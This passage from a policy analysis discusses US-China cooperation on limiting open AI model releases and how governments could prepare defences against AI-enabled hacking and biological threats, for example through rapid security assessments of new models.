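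Hedlin thinks an agreement would be easier if both countries had leading open models, because each would give up something similar. Otherwise China might see an American proposal as an excuse to hold back Chinese industry. Remler is more sceptical of Chinese commitments and argues that for the Chinese Communist Party, "AI safety" includes political control. A narrow agreement would avoid much of that dispute. Amodei suggests the two countries might cooperate on preventing biological weapons made with AI, since an outbreak would threaten both. Hacking would be harder to cover because both governments have their own uses for it.

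### Preparing for abilities that will spread anyway

Preparation can help even if rivals don't delay publishing. In the worked example, repairs that take six months are worth only $12 million on average because a rival usually publishes before they are finished. If governments paid for enough maintainers to finish in four months, the repairs would be worth the full $60 million, even if no other developer changed its plans.

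Defenders also need to know quickly what a new model can do. Remler recommends that the US Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release. By June 2026 the department had published only three, all weeks or months late. He also wants the government's cybersecurity agency to issue alerts about these models. Assessments and alerts would also be useful for American open models, since attackers can download those too.

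A three-day assessment would have to rely on tests and staff that were ready before the release. Assessors could warn hospitals and utilities which attacks to expect, but the warning would do little for organisations with no one to act on it. Özcan and colleagues therefore call for investment in public institutions' ability to monitor and respond to misuse, alongside any rules on publication.

Biology is the hardest case for this approach. Amodei points to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid vaccines, as a sign that building defences against a new pandemic virus would take years even if all went well. A five-month delay would be too short to build them, so governments would need to start well before a model reached the dangerous threshold.
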